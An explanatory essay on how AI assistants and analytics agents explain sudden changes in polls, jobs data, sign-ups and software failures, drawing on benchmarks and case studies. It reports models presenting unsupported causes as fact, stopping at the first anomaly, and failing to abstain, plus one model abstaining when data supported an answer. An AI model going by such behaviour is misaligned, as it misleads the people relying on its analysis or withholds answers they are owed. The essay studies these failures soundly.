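When the times were wrong, only 36 percent of GLM-5.3-Flash's runs flagged that something didn't fit. That figure overstates how often the model noticed the error, since 11 percent of runs raised the same complaint when the times were correct. Another 35 percent of the runs with wrong times chose an answer by matching a story's tone to the score at those times, much as the hindsight attributor matched a dull article about Ethereum to a sharp fall.

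These results are limited because another language model labelled the runs, and a second labeller agreed with it only moderately about which runs had the tested model flagging a problem. Also, none of the questions were about causes. A model that fails to compare dates in a puzzle might still compare them when someone asks about a cause, but it would be unwise to count on that. Ordinary software can compare an article's publication time with the minute the price moved, and discard late articles before the model reads them.

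The basketball result, in which order took the place of clock times, fits an earlier finding. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 model on thousands of sentences about made-up events, such as "event1 preceded event2". The sentences gave the order of the events in time but no information about causes. The researchers then tested whether the model would infer that the earlier event had caused the later one.

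When the training sentences always mentioned the earlier event first, the model inferred that the earlier event caused the later one in 92.59 percent of cases if the test kept that order ("X causes Y"), but in only 1.85 percent if the test reversed it ("Y is caused by X"). When the training sentences mentioned the later event first ("event2 followed event1"), the figures were 0 percent for "X causes Y" and 100 percent for "Y is caused by X". The model had learned the order of the names in the sentence, not the order of the events in time.

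Mixing the two kinds of sentence largely fixed this but revealed the post hoc mistake. The model treated the earlier event as the cause more often than the one in three expected by chance, and the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, did so more often than the smallest. Llama 2 is an old model, and the experiment tested what it absorbed in training rather than how it read a page it was given, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants. The remedy may be more lasting. When Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements that some events had caused others and some had not, the model more often answered that there was no causal link between pairs it had not been told about.

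## The apparent swing to Romney after the October 2012 debate

Unlike a prediction market price, which records exactly what traders paid, a poll estimates what the public thinks. It can move because the pollster reached different people, even when nobody has changed their mind. Something like this happened in the 2012 US presidential election.

On 3 October President Barack Obama, a Democrat, debated Mitt Romney, his Republican challenger, in Denver. Pew Research Center's *Romney's Strong Debate Performance Erases Obama's Lead* (2012) reported that 66 percent of registered voters thought Romney had done better, while 20 percent chose Obama. Among likely voters, Obama had led by 51 to 43 percent in mid-September, but Romney led by 49 to 45 in the four days after the debate.

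Journalists also drew the conclusion in Pew's headline. On PBS, Burlij (2012), in *Post-Debate Polls Show Romney on Rise*, linked the change to Romney's "convincing debate victory". KPBS's *Romney's Debate Performance Swings Polls In His Favor* (2012) added that Gallup's tracking poll had tightened to 47–47. A day earlier, Political Wire's *Romney Erases Obama's Lead* (2012) had reported Gallup's figures as 50–45 to Obama. The two results probably covered different days of interviews, but only the 47–47 tie fitted the account of a swing to Romney.

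But other polls supported Pew's result. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) reports that Romney led in nine of the twelve polls conducted in the week after the debate.

### Who took part

Pew also asked people which party they identified with. The table covers likely voters and leaves out the few who named no party and didn't call themselves independent.

| Party | Share of sample, September | Share of sample, October | Obama–Romney, September | Obama–Romney, October |
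|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 29% | 36% | 5–92 | 7–91 |
| Democrat | 39% | 31% | 93–5 | 94–5 |
| Independent | 30% | 30% | 45–44 | 42–46 |

Support within each party barely moved, but the October sample had more Republicans and fewer Democrats. We can combine October's answers with September's party mix to see how much this mattered:

Obama: 0.29 × 7 + 0.39 × 94 + 0.30 × 42 = 51.3 percent

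Romney: 0.29 × 91 + 0.39 × 5 + 0.30 × 46 = 42.1 percent

Obama would still have led by about 9 points in October if the poll's party mix had been the same as in September. The same calculation with September's answers also gives a lead of about 9 points, so nearly all of the swing came from the change in the party mix.

This doesn't prove that opinion stood still. Some people may have started calling themselves Republicans because they liked what they saw in the debate. But that is less likely to be the whole explanation, because Pew also found a shift in how registered voters recalled voting in 2008. The share who recalled voting for Obama fell from 47 to 42 percent, while the share who recalled voting for John McCain rose from 32 to 37 percent. The debate couldn't have changed how people voted in 2008, though it might have changed what they remembered or admitted.

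The alternative is differential nonresponse, a shift in who agrees to answer a poll. Suppose a pollster calls 10,000 Democrats and 10,000 Republicans, who all support their party's candidate. Normally 5 percent of each group takes part, so the sample has 500 of each and the race looks tied. After the Democratic candidate has a bad debate, some Democrats don't feel like discussing politics, and only 4.5 percent take part. Republicans are keener than usual, and 5.5 percent do. The sample now has 450 Democrats and 550 Republicans, which gives the Republican a 10-point lead even though nobody has changed sides and only one in 200 of the people called has behaved differently.

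Pollsters try to correct unbalanced samples by weighting, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. But most polls weight by characteristics such as age, sex, race and education. If a Democrat hangs up and a Republican who matches on all of these answers instead, weighting won't correct for the change.

Pew's October poll contains a hint that enthusiasm had changed in this way. The share of Romney's supporters who had given the election a lot of thought rose from 73 to 82 percent, while the share among Obama's supporters stayed just under 70.

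### Asking the same people again

Gelman and colleagues could separate the two explanations because they interviewed the same people before and after the debate. They ran a daily poll on the Xbox for the last 45 days of the campaign and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Their main analysis uses the 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate. These people gave about four interviews each.

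The panel did not represent the electorate, since 93 percent of its members were men and two-thirds were under 30. But it was large enough to include more than 5,000 women. Gelman and colleagues divided voters into 6,528 types by sex, race, age, education and state. They estimated how each type would vote with a statistical model that uses data from similar types when one has few respondents. They then weighted each type by its share of the 2008 electorate.

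With this adjustment, Obama's share of the two-candidate vote fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as it did in the ordinary polls. The researchers then added party, ideology and 2008 vote to the model, which raised the number of types to 176,256. With these added, the fall was only two to three points, and Obama kept his lead throughout the campaign. The panelists had all stated their party when they first joined, so the debate could not have influenced that answer.

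Very few voters switched between Obama and Romney. Using 12,425 panelists who responded in both the week before the debate and the week after, Gelman and colleagues estimated that 0.5 percent of voters moved from Obama to Romney and 0.2 percent moved the other way. Obama lost more supporters to "other", which included the undecided, than to Romney. Most of Romney's new supporters had been undecided.

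The Xbox players were volunteers, so it is useful to check their results against a second panel. The research organisation RAND questioned a fixed group of 3,666 people every week and paid them two dollars an interview. About 80 percent responded, compared with Pew's usual rate of below 10 percent. In the invented example above, the same change in behaviour would have produced a lead of only 0.6 points if the response rate had been 80 percent. RAND's estimate of Obama's two-candidate share fell no lower than 51 percent, close to the Xbox figure of 50, while Pew's fell from 55 to 48.

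"Mythical" is too strong a word for the swing that remained. A fall of two or three points in Obama's share cuts his lead by four to six points, and he won the election by about four. The debate probably did cost him support, so an assistant that dismissed the whole swing as noise would leave out a real cause. The debate probably also caused much of the swing that wasn't real, by changing who wanted to take a survey. Journalists were therefore largely right that the debate had moved the polls, but they overestimated how many voters had changed their minds. Part of Pew's drop may also have been regression to the mean, since Obama's 8-point lead in its September poll was about twice his average lead in other polls.

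A poll that misses Democrats too dispirited to answer could still predict the result if those people are also too dispirited to vote. Gelman and colleagues call this defence of the ordinary polls speculative, and they found that Democrats were answering surveys as readily as before by the third debate, on 22 October. A few days later, Pew Research Center's *Presidential Race Dead Even; Romney Maintains Turnout Edge* (2012) put the candidates level at 47 percent among likely voters.

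### How large a change has to be

Even when willingness to respond stays the same, two polls will differ by chance. The margin of error, like the control limits on a business metric, shows how much variation to expect when nothing has happened. For a candidate with 48 percent in a random sample of 1,000 people, the standard error is:

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 1000) = 1.58 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent margin, 3.1 points. If the candidate has 45 percent in the next poll, that result has a standard error of 1.57. The errors of two separate samples combine as squares, so the margin on the difference is:

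1.96 × √(1.58² + 1.57²) = 4.4 points

The 3-point fall is smaller than this, so chance alone could easily have produced it. But the polls don't show that support held steady either, since they are compatible with anything from a fall of 7.4 points to a rise of 1.4.

Leads are more volatile than each candidate's share, because a sample with too many of one candidate's supporters usually has too few of the other's. The table gives the margins of error for two candidates on 48 percent each, again with 1,000 people in each poll.

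| Measurement | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| One candidate's support in one poll | 3.1 points |
| Change in that support between two polls | 4.4 points |
| The lead in one poll | 6.1 points |
| Change in the lead between two polls | 8.6 points |

Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a similar example, in which a lead grows from 5 points to 8 but the margin of error on that change is 8 points. Two polls are rarely enough to establish a change of this size, but a series of polls moving gradually in one direction can be good evidence of a trend.

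Pew's 2012 swing would have passed this test, because the lead moved by 12 points and the margin of error on the change, allowing for weighting, was about 8. The formula assumes that respondents are a random sample in both polls, so it can rule out chance but not differential nonresponse.

Total polling error is also larger than sampling error. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls that put the historical margin at 6 or 7 points instead of the usual 3. We shouldn't just double the margins in the table, though, because some errors cancel out in a comparison. A pollster whose samples always have two points too few Republicans can still measure a change correctly. Errors that vary from week to week, such as differential nonresponse, don't cancel out.

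### Trump's approval after the 2026 midterms

Some events do change opinion a great deal. Gelman and colleagues, writing on the politics site Good Authority, accepted that large swings occur in other settings. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the share of Democrats who considered Russia a major threat rose sharply, while the share of Republicans who did so fell. A change in the mix of Democrats and Republicans polled can't easily explain opposite movements within the two parties. Even so, Pew Research Center used this example to warn journalists that it is "dangerous to ascribe causality".

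Good evidence that an event moved opinion would be several pollsters finding the change while the party mix in their samples stayed stable. Even better evidence would be the same people giving different answers when interviewed again. In 2012 several pollsters found the change, but their agreement wasn't enough to show that opinion had moved, because differential nonresponse affected all their polls at once.

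A recent case is the fall in Trump's approval rating after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Stevenson (2026), in *How Trump’s approval rating has changed since midterms drubbing*, described an Economist/YouGov poll taken in the three days after the vote. Among 3,166 registered voters, Trump's net approval (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove) was −26, seven points lower than in the last survey before the election. If that survey was equally large, the margin of error on the change was about 6 points, so chance probably does not explain the fall. Stevenson warned that one survey could not show that the election result caused it.

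A few days later, Stevenson's article *Trump's approval rating keeps falling after midterm losses* (2026) linked a record low of 32 percent approval to inflation and the conflict with Iran. But that figure was for US citizens and the earlier 36 percent was for registered voters, so the difference doesn't reliably measure change. The article also cited similar ratings from other pollsters as evidence of a wider decline. These included a Pew survey published on 8 October, almost four weeks before the election, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Reuters had reported as showing approval holding at 32 percent. These polls are good evidence that Trump was unpopular, but not that he became less popular after the vote.

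An average of many polls moved much less. *How Donald Trump's approval rating has changed three weeks after midterms* (Stanton, 2026) gave the average as −20 on 5 November and −21.7 on 24 November. Grant Davis Reeher, a political scientist at Syracuse University, told Newsweek that the midterms did not appear to have had a significant additional effect.

A panel provides the best evidence of a change in one part of the electorate. *Donald Trump’s approval rating erodes among his core coalition* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that the research company Prolific had questioned the same Americans before and after the vote. Among those without a college degree, Trump's net approval was −34 in late October, −35 just before election day and −42 afterwards. Some disappointed Trump supporters may have skipped the last round, but because Prolific interviewed the same group repeatedly, a change in the sample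 is a less likely explanation for the drop than it would be in an ordinary poll.

The cause is less clear. Analysts quoted in the article blamed inflation and the price of petrol and groceries, which are plausible reasons for Trump's low approval among these voters but don't explain why it held steady for two readings and then dropped. The election result fits the timing better, but so does any other news from those weeks. An assistant could fairly have said that Trump's overall rating had slipped by less than two points, that the fall among people without degrees was probably real, and that nobody had established why it happened.

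### Advice for journalists

Published guidance would prevent some of these mistakes. The Associated Press's 2018 rules, reproduced in *For Newsrooms* (2018), allow journalists to infer a change in opinion only from polls with the same methods and question wording. That rules out comparing a poll of registered voters with a poll of all citizens. It would not have stopped journalists from reporting Pew's 2012 swing as a change in opinion, since both of Pew's polls used the same question and much the same method. The rules also urge care with polls taken just after a debate, but because the change in opinion may be temporary, not because opinion may have changed little.

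A later version of the AP's advice, in the American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys*, comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires pollsters to correct for some kinds of people being more likely to respond than others. *A Journalist's Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys*, from AAPOR, the main American association of pollsters, tells reporters to compare the interview dates with recent events. It describes weighting mainly in terms of demographics, the adjustment that failed in 2012.

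BBC guidelines from 2016 told journalists to write that polls "suggest" something, never that they "prove" or "show" it. *BBC banned from leading news bulletins on opinion polls* (Ponsford, 2016) reports that the guidelines also called for particular scepticism about results that "defy trends without convincing explanation". The exception for results with a convincing explanation weakens the rule, because a plausible story can exempt a misleading poll from scrutiny. In October 2012, the debate gave everyone such an explanation for the apparent swing to Romney.

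*Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026), a statement by the European Survey Research Association, gives the most useful advice for this case. It recommends great caution with polls taken shortly after a major event, and suggests that long-running panels of randomly chosen people may be better suited to measuring the event's effect. Panel organisers already know a lot about each member, so they can correct for who drops out. Gelman and colleagues made that kind of correction with their Xbox players, though the association is very sceptical of such volunteer samples.

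No published tests appear to measure how well AI assistants explain changes in polls. Pew's 2012 figures would make a good test if the names and dates were changed so that a model couldn't recall the answer. A good assistant would notice the change in the sample's party mix before crediting the debate. A second version could keep the mix constant and change the support within each party, to catch an assistant that always blames nonresponse.

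### Jobs figures

The monthly US payroll figure is easy to misread in similar ways. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the change in employment from a survey of employers. The margin of error at 90 percent confidence is more than 120,000 jobs either way, so a reported gain of 80,000 is compatible with a small loss. The bureau revises each estimate twice over the next two months, partly because some employers reply late.

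In August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of May's job gain from 144,000 to 19,000, and June's from 147,000 to 14,000. Anyone who had explained in July why hiring held up in June was mostly explaining jobs that the bureau soon removed from its estimate. But the same survey also showed a loss of about 20 million jobs in April 2020. That was far too large for sampling error or revisions to account for, and an assistant should have attributed it to the pandemic without hesitation.

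## A fall in weekly sign-ups

A company that counts its own sign-ups has no sampling error, because it records every one. The count still varies from week to week, since each person decides separately whether to join. Suppose an online service has these weekly totals, which are invented, like all its other figures below:

1,020, 985, 1,043, 1,001, 967, 1,034, 1,012, 978, 1,026, 994, 931

The last figure is 6 percent lower than the one before it, and a manager asks an AI assistant why.

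### Is there anything to explain?

In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart to distinguish two kinds of variation, which Quality Magazine calls routine and exceptional. Routine variation is noise, while exceptional variation has a specific cause, such as a broken web page.

For a single weekly number, the calculation starts with the average of the ten earlier weeks, which is 1,006. The next step is to take the change between each pair of neighbouring weeks, ignoring its direction: 35, 58, 42, 34, 67, 22, 34, 48 and 32. NIST's *Individuals Control Charts*, from the US standards agency, uses these "moving ranges" to measure how much a process varies. Their average is 41.3, so the control limits are:

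1,006 ± 2.66 × 41.3 = 896 and 1,116

The multiplier 2.66 places the limits three standard deviations from the average, because in random data the average moving range is about 1.13 standard deviations (3 / 1.128 = 2.66).

The week with 931 sign-ups is inside the limits, so the assistant has no good reason to name a cause, but it is a close call. Sign-ups happened to zigzag over these ten weeks, which inflates the moving ranges and so widens the limits. The ordinary standard deviation of the ten weeks is only 25, which puts 931 almost exactly three standard deviations below the average. But if about 1,006 people a week join independently of one another, chance alone should give a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,006). A week at least this far from the average would then happen about once a year.

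Ten weeks is also a short history. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of control charts in health care, recommends at least 12 data points and preferably 20 to 30.

The chart assumes that the series has no trend, no season and no strong autocorrelation, which is a tendency for each week to resemble the one before. If weekly sign-ups normally rose by 20 each week, a flat month would be bad news even though every week stayed inside the old limits. Autocorrelation shrinks the moving ranges, which makes the limits too narrow. *Statistical process control of mortality series* found persistent autocorrelation in monthly deaths in intensive care, and warns that it may cause more false alarms.

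A manager who looks only at the limits can also miss a small but lasting change. If the true average dropped by 5 percent, to 956, only about one week in twenty would fall below 896. The service would typically lose about 1,000 sign-ups before the chart gave a signal. Extra rules help catch such changes sooner. One common rule gives a signal when two weeks out of three are more than two standard deviations below the average, which here means below 933.

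The assistant could therefore answer: "931 is within the normal range, though near the bottom, and I can't identify a cause. If either of the next two weeks is below 933, it would be worth looking for one."

### What a false explanation costs

The manager may want to act anyway. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who popularised Shewhart's methods, used a funnel experiment to show why this can backfire. Someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target on a sheet of paper, and each marble comes to rest a little way off. The Deming Institute describes the experiment as a lesson about "tampering", or changing a process without first studying why it varies.

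Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules for aiming the funnel. The first is to leave it alone. The second is to correct each miss by moving the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction from its last position. The second rule gives worse results than the first because each miss combines the new marble's random error with the correction for the previous marble's error. The two errors are independent, so their variances add. This doubles the variance and increases the typical miss by 41 percent.

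If the manager had followed the second rule and raised or cut the advertising budget to cancel each week's deviation, the average distance from 1,006 over the ten weeks before the fall would have risen from 21 sign-ups to 39. That increase is larger than usual because high weeks in this series tended to be followed by low ones, and low weeks by high ones.

The manager might also overestimate the effect of a campaign. If a campaign run after the week of 931 brought in 75 extra people, the next week would, with average luck, have 1,081 sign-ups. The manager would probably credit the campaign with the whole rise of 150, although half of it would be regression to the mean.

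Deming's fourth rule is to place the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped. Reshef notes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that this takes the results further and further from the target. The Deming Institute gives a similar example of tampering, in which a company resets its sales quota to match the latest output.

Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that Deming's demonstration doesn't fit many factories. Engineers in the continuous process industries had adjusted processes towards a target for decades with excellent results. When deviations persist enough that the correlation between one week's deviation and the next is above 0.5, Deming's second rule reduces the variance instead of increasing it. So the manager's corrections would be reasonable if bad weeks tended to come in long runs, but they don't here.

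Some evidence suggests that showing people the limits improves decisions. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, a study of control charts in hospitals, cites a randomised trial that linked using the charts to fewer adverse surgical outcomes.

### If the figure had been 820

A week of 820 sign-ups would be 186 below the average and well outside the limits. An assistant should then look for a cause, starting with the easiest checks that could end the search.

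The number itself may be wrong. A new version of the app may have stopped recording some sign-ups, or a colleague may have redefined "sign-up" to exclude people who haven't confirmed their email address. If the company's database gained 1,003 accounts that week, people were joining as usual and only the way sign-ups were counted had changed.

The next thing to check is the season. *DataSage* (2025), a paper that presents a data-analysis system, describes an earlier agent, AgentPoirot, that attributed a sharp drop in sales in northern China in early February to random variance. The drop coincided with the Spring Festival, a major holiday that disrupts commerce, so the agent could have found the cause on a calendar. Comparing the same week in earlier years is a good check, but the festival's date moves, so the comparison should be aligned to the holiday rather than the week number.

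If the fall is real and not seasonal, the assistant can break it down by segment. The table divides the same 820 people in two ways, by where they signed up and by how they arrived.

| Segment | Usual week | This week | Change | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android app | 400 | 262 | −138 | 74% |
| iPhone app | 350 | 330 | −20 | 11% |
| Website | 256 | 228 | −28 | 15% |
| From advertisements | 300 | 205 | −95 | 51% |
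| From search engines | 406 | 355 | −51 | 27% |
| Directly | 300 | 260 | −40 | 22% |

Android accounts for 74 percent of the fall and advertisements for 51 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because many people who arrive from advertisements use Android. Both figures describe the fall more precisely, but they don't explain what caused it. Android sign-ups could have fallen because the new Android version had a faulty form, because the company cut its advertising to Android users, or because a rival launched an Android app.

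More data can help to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that 8,000 people opened the Android sign-up form, the same as usual, but the share who completed it fell from 5 percent to 3.3 percent. Less advertising should have reduced the number who opened the form, so the leading explanation becomes the form itself, which the company had redesigned that week.

Breakdowns can also mislead because some segment always falls the most. If the service had 20 segments of about 50 sign-ups each, the worst would typically be down by about a quarter in an ordinary week. An assistant that ran this breakdown on the week with 931 sign-ups would also find a segment to blame.

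The iPhone app kept the old form, so it can serve as a comparison group for estimating how much of the fall the new form caused. Its sign-ups fell by 6 percent. If Android sign-ups would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage, there would have been 377 instead of 262, so something specific to Android accounts for about 115 of the lost sign-ups.

An experiment doesn't need that assumption. The company could show the old form to a random half of Android visitors the following week. Suppose 200 of 4,000 people complete the old form and 142 of 4,000 complete the new one. The gap is 1.45 percentage points, or 3.2 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Across 8,000 visitors, the new form would mean about 116 fewer sign-ups a week. A company can get this comparison without undoing anything if it releases new versions to a random fraction of users first.

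Without the form's effect, the total would have been about 936, which is inside the control limits, so the other 70 missing sign-ups need no separate explanation. But the experiment's margin of error is wide. The form could have reduced sign-ups by anywhere from 45 to 187, which is between a quarter of the fall and all of it.

### Estimating an effect without an experiment

If the company had given everyone the new form at once and couldn't bring back the old one, an analyst could use an interrupted time series. This method fits one equation to the weeks before and after the event:

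sign-ups = a + b × week + c × (1 after the event, 0 before) + d × weeks since the event

Here b is the old trend, c is the sudden jump and d is the change in trend. A line through the first ten weeks falls by about one sign-up a week and predicts 1,000 for the eleventh. A result of 820 would be about 180 below that. The analyst can't tell from one week whether the drop will last, so they need several more to estimate both c and d.

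The method assumes that the old level and trend would have continued without the event, and that nothing else changed at the same time. If prices also rose that week, the estimate of the form's effect would include the effect of the price rise.

CausalImpact, introduced in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen et al., 2015), also uses comparison series. These might be sign-ups in a country that kept the old form, or visits to a related website. The method uses data from before the event to estimate how sign-ups moved with those series, allowing for a drifting baseline and seasonal patterns. It then predicts what sign-ups would have been without the event, with a range of uncertainty. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual figures and the prediction.

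Comparison series can account for some outside changes, such as a holiday that affects every country. But the method assumes that the event did not affect those series and that their relationship with sign-ups stayed the same. If people who gave up on the Android form joined through the website instead, website sign-ups would be a poor comparison. The faulty form would increase them, making the prediction too high and the estimated loss too large.

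Neither method identifies the cause, because the analyst supplies the date of a candidate cause and the estimate includes the effects of everything that changed around then. An analyst who chooses the date because sign-ups fell that week also makes the result look more impressive than it is.

### What analytics assistants do

Most of the checks above are easy to automate, but product documentation describes only some of them. ThoughtSpot's *Why questions in Spotter* explains that if a user asks "Why did sales drop?" without giving a period, the company's assistant compares the last two data points and tells the user so. For the sign-ups, it would compare 994 with 931. The page doesn't describe a test for whether such a difference is routine. Microsoft's *Apply insights in Power BI to explain fluctuations in visuals* describes a feature that also bases its explanations on the change from the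 previous point, and says users can "discover the cause with just a few clicks".

Mixpanel's *Root Cause Analysis* describes a check for noise. For weekly data, the software compares the latest figure with roughly the previous nine weeks and treats a gap of two or more standard deviations as a real anomaly. The week with 931 sign-ups is 2.8 standard deviations below the average, so Mixpanel would try to explain a week that is routine by Shewhart's limits. Because the spread is estimated from only nine weeks, about one ordinary week in ten would be flagged. The software also checks for recurring patterns by weekday and hour of day, but the documentation doesn't mention comparing a week with the same week in earlier years.

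Mixpanel then calculates each segment's share of the total change. If sign-ups fell by the same percentage everywhere, it would attribute 80 percent of the fall to a country with 80 percent of the users. Microsoft avoids this by looking for segments whose share of the total has changed. It correctly points out that a breakdown explains nothing when everything moves by the same percentage. But the example on its page wrongly suggests strong sales of "Computers and TV and Audio" as the explanation. Sales of TV and audio grew by only 23 percent, while sales of computers and home appliances grew by 63 percent.

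The claims made for these tools often go beyond what their methods can do. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Google's AI advisors* that the assistant in Google Analytics would "pinpoint the root cause" of a spike or drop. According to Google's help page, the assistant answers questions about a website's data using only that website's Analytics account. The account can show that fewer people arrived from search engines, but it usually won't record a rival's launch or a cut in the advertising budget. Mixpanel's tool doesn't yet consider experiments or users' notes about events, so it would miss the test of the two forms.

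Amplitude, another analytics company, designed its assistant to read experiments, software releases and notes. Amplitude's *Making Diagnostic Analytics Trustworthy* reports that the company went ahead once the system could produce a correct insight 80 percent of the time. The measure it found most meaningful was whether an answer contained at least one correct insight, so an answer with one true cause and three false ones would pass. Analysts had also already found the root cause in each test case, so a system can score well on these cases and still invent causes for ordinary weeks.

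Amplitude's assistant reports its confidence and can offer several explanations, which is better than forcing a single answer. But even a hedged explanation needs evidence. *OR-License* (2026), a test of AI agents on business planning problems, includes guidance against presenting an unsupported explanation as a cause "merely by adding 'possibly'". Under that guidance, agents also need evidence before calling one cause the most likely. By that standard, "possibly the new form" would be a fair answer for the week with 820 sign-ups once the assistant had found that fewer people were completing the form, but it would be a guess for the week with 931.

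### Tests of data-analysis agents

Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, tested an internal agent at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services. They asked it 50 business questions three times each, with two versions of the underlying model. The stronger version gave a complete, plausible answer in all 30 of its runs on finance questions, but in 27 of them it skipped the breakdown that the company's experts expected. In one case its revenue figures were within about 0.3 percent of the right ones, but it hadn't separated the number of projects from the revenue per project, so it couldn't show which of the two had changed revenue.

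The stronger version also changed the tables it used or its reading of the question between runs on 41 of the 50 questions, so a manager who asked twice might get two different, equally fluent answers. A simple check is to ask the same question several times and distrust an explanation that keeps changing. Consistent answers are weaker grounds for trust, because an agent can repeat the same mistake.

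An agent may also fail to admit that the data can't give an answer. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested agents on generated fictional scenarios with known causes and data to analyse. In some, a hidden factor affected both the supposed cause and the outcome in a way that no analysis of the available data could untangle, so the correct response was to abstain. The more realistic exam had 16 tasks of this kind, each run three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to abstain in 2 of the 48 attempts (4.2 percent), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed in 23 (47.9 percent), a figure that includes invalid answers.

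Some models also abstained when the data supported an answer. Of the cases on a harder exam where OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 abstained or should have, it abstained wrongly in 16.8 percent and failed to abstain in 10.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra made almost no errors of either kind on that exam, so a model can be cautious about unsupported causes without withholding supported ones.

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let agents run their own experiments. The agent had 15 experiments to find out why a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, had lost output, and to recommend a fix. It could adjust about 25 controls, some of which only relieved the symptoms. The agent passed if its fix recovered at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement and its account of the causes was mostly right. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 percent of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-6.1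 Sol in 32 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent.

Most of the agents' failures came from not finding a working fix, since agents that tried one almost always recommended it. The strongest models often tested the right controls but missed the right setting or combination. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' roles at random, which made general knowledge an unreliable guide and the test harder in that respect than a typical business problem. An assistant investigating the fall in sign-ups, by contrast, could reasonably suspect a redesigned form from the start.

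Nearly every attempt failed on systems with two independent causes. GPT-6 Astra found an adequate fix in about 6 percent of them, Claude Opus 5.5 in 2 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. Real metrics can also fall for two reasons at once, and an agent that stops after finding a faulty form would miss a price rise in the same week.

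## Software failures whose cause is known

Engineers can often establish why part of a website failed, and researchers can break a test system on purpose so that they know the cause in advance. In both cases, they can check whether an explanation is right, which is rarely possible when a share price falls. Root-cause analysis, the search for the fault that started a failure, therefore shows more clearly than markets do how language models explain sudden changes.

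### What a task contains

A large website usually consists of many small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. If an online shop's shipping service slows down, its checkout service has to wait, and customers see a broken checkout. To find the cause, an engineer has to trace the problem from the checkout service back to the shipping service.

The evidence comes in three forms, together called telemetry. Metrics are regular measurements, such as processor use each minute. Logs are messages that programs write as they run. Each trace follows one request from service to service and shows where it was delayed.

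*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns 335 software failures into diagnosis tasks, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry from a telecom database, a bank and an online market. Each question gives a half-hour window and the number of failures in it, and asks for one or more of three things: the component where the trouble began, the time it began, and the reason, such as heavy disk reading. The prompt lists every possible component and reason. An answer scores one point if everything requested is right and zero otherwise.

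The best system in 2025 used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code that searched the telemetry. It solved 11.34 percent of the tasks, and none of those that asked for all three items.

### Results in 2026

LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page, which collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9 percent. RCAFlow, using an older model, did better by following written troubleshooting procedures. Its results for the three systems, reported in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026), add up to 138 of the 335 failures solved, or 41 percent. Without its store of troubleshooting knowledge, RCAFlow solved only about 12 percent.

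*Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) describes a similar benchmark with deliberately injected faults. It has 754 cases of 57 kinds, in a demonstration shop and a demonstration train-ticket service. Each case preserves the state of the broken system, which an agent can examine with ordinary diagnostic tools. The best scores were 78 percent for the shop and 68 percent for the ticket service. These aren't directly comparable with OpenRCA's scores because the systems, the faults and the way agents get their evidence differ.

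Other tests were harder. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* reported that leading models scored below 50 percent at diagnosing failures in Kubernetes, software that runs many services across a group of machines. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 deliberately introduced failures, and on average the models found the exact set of causes in 20.7 percent of them. Developers have since released stronger models, so the kinds of mistakes these studies found are now more useful than the scores.

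### The first anomaly and the loudest

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran five models on all of OpenRCA and examined the 1,675 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted the mistakes in each attempt, which could contain several, and the researchers checked its sorting.

| Mistake | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Read a story into the data that the values did not support | 71.2% |
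| Skipped relevant components or measurements | 63.9% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% |
| Relied on only one kind of telemetry | 26.9% |
| Analysed the wrong period | 23.3% |
| Accepted a finding without checking it against other data | 18.6% |

The third row covers agents that blamed the first anomaly they found and stopped looking. Stopping early was also the most common mistake in *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026), which examined 100 failed diagnoses by a simple agent. In 57 of them, the agent stopped before it reached the true cause. In another 35, it listed the true cause but ranked something else higher, and in the remaining 8, it found evidence of the true cause but left it out of the answer.

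Blaming the most abnormal component also works badly. Gopal and Krishnan tried a simple program that ranks components by how far their measurements depart from normal. The right component was among its top three in only 14 percent of cases, about what chance would give. When the researchers specified which level of the system to examine, such as whole machines or individual services, the figure rose to 64 percent. The size of an anomaly is therefore a poor starting point, but it is informative once the search is narrow enough.

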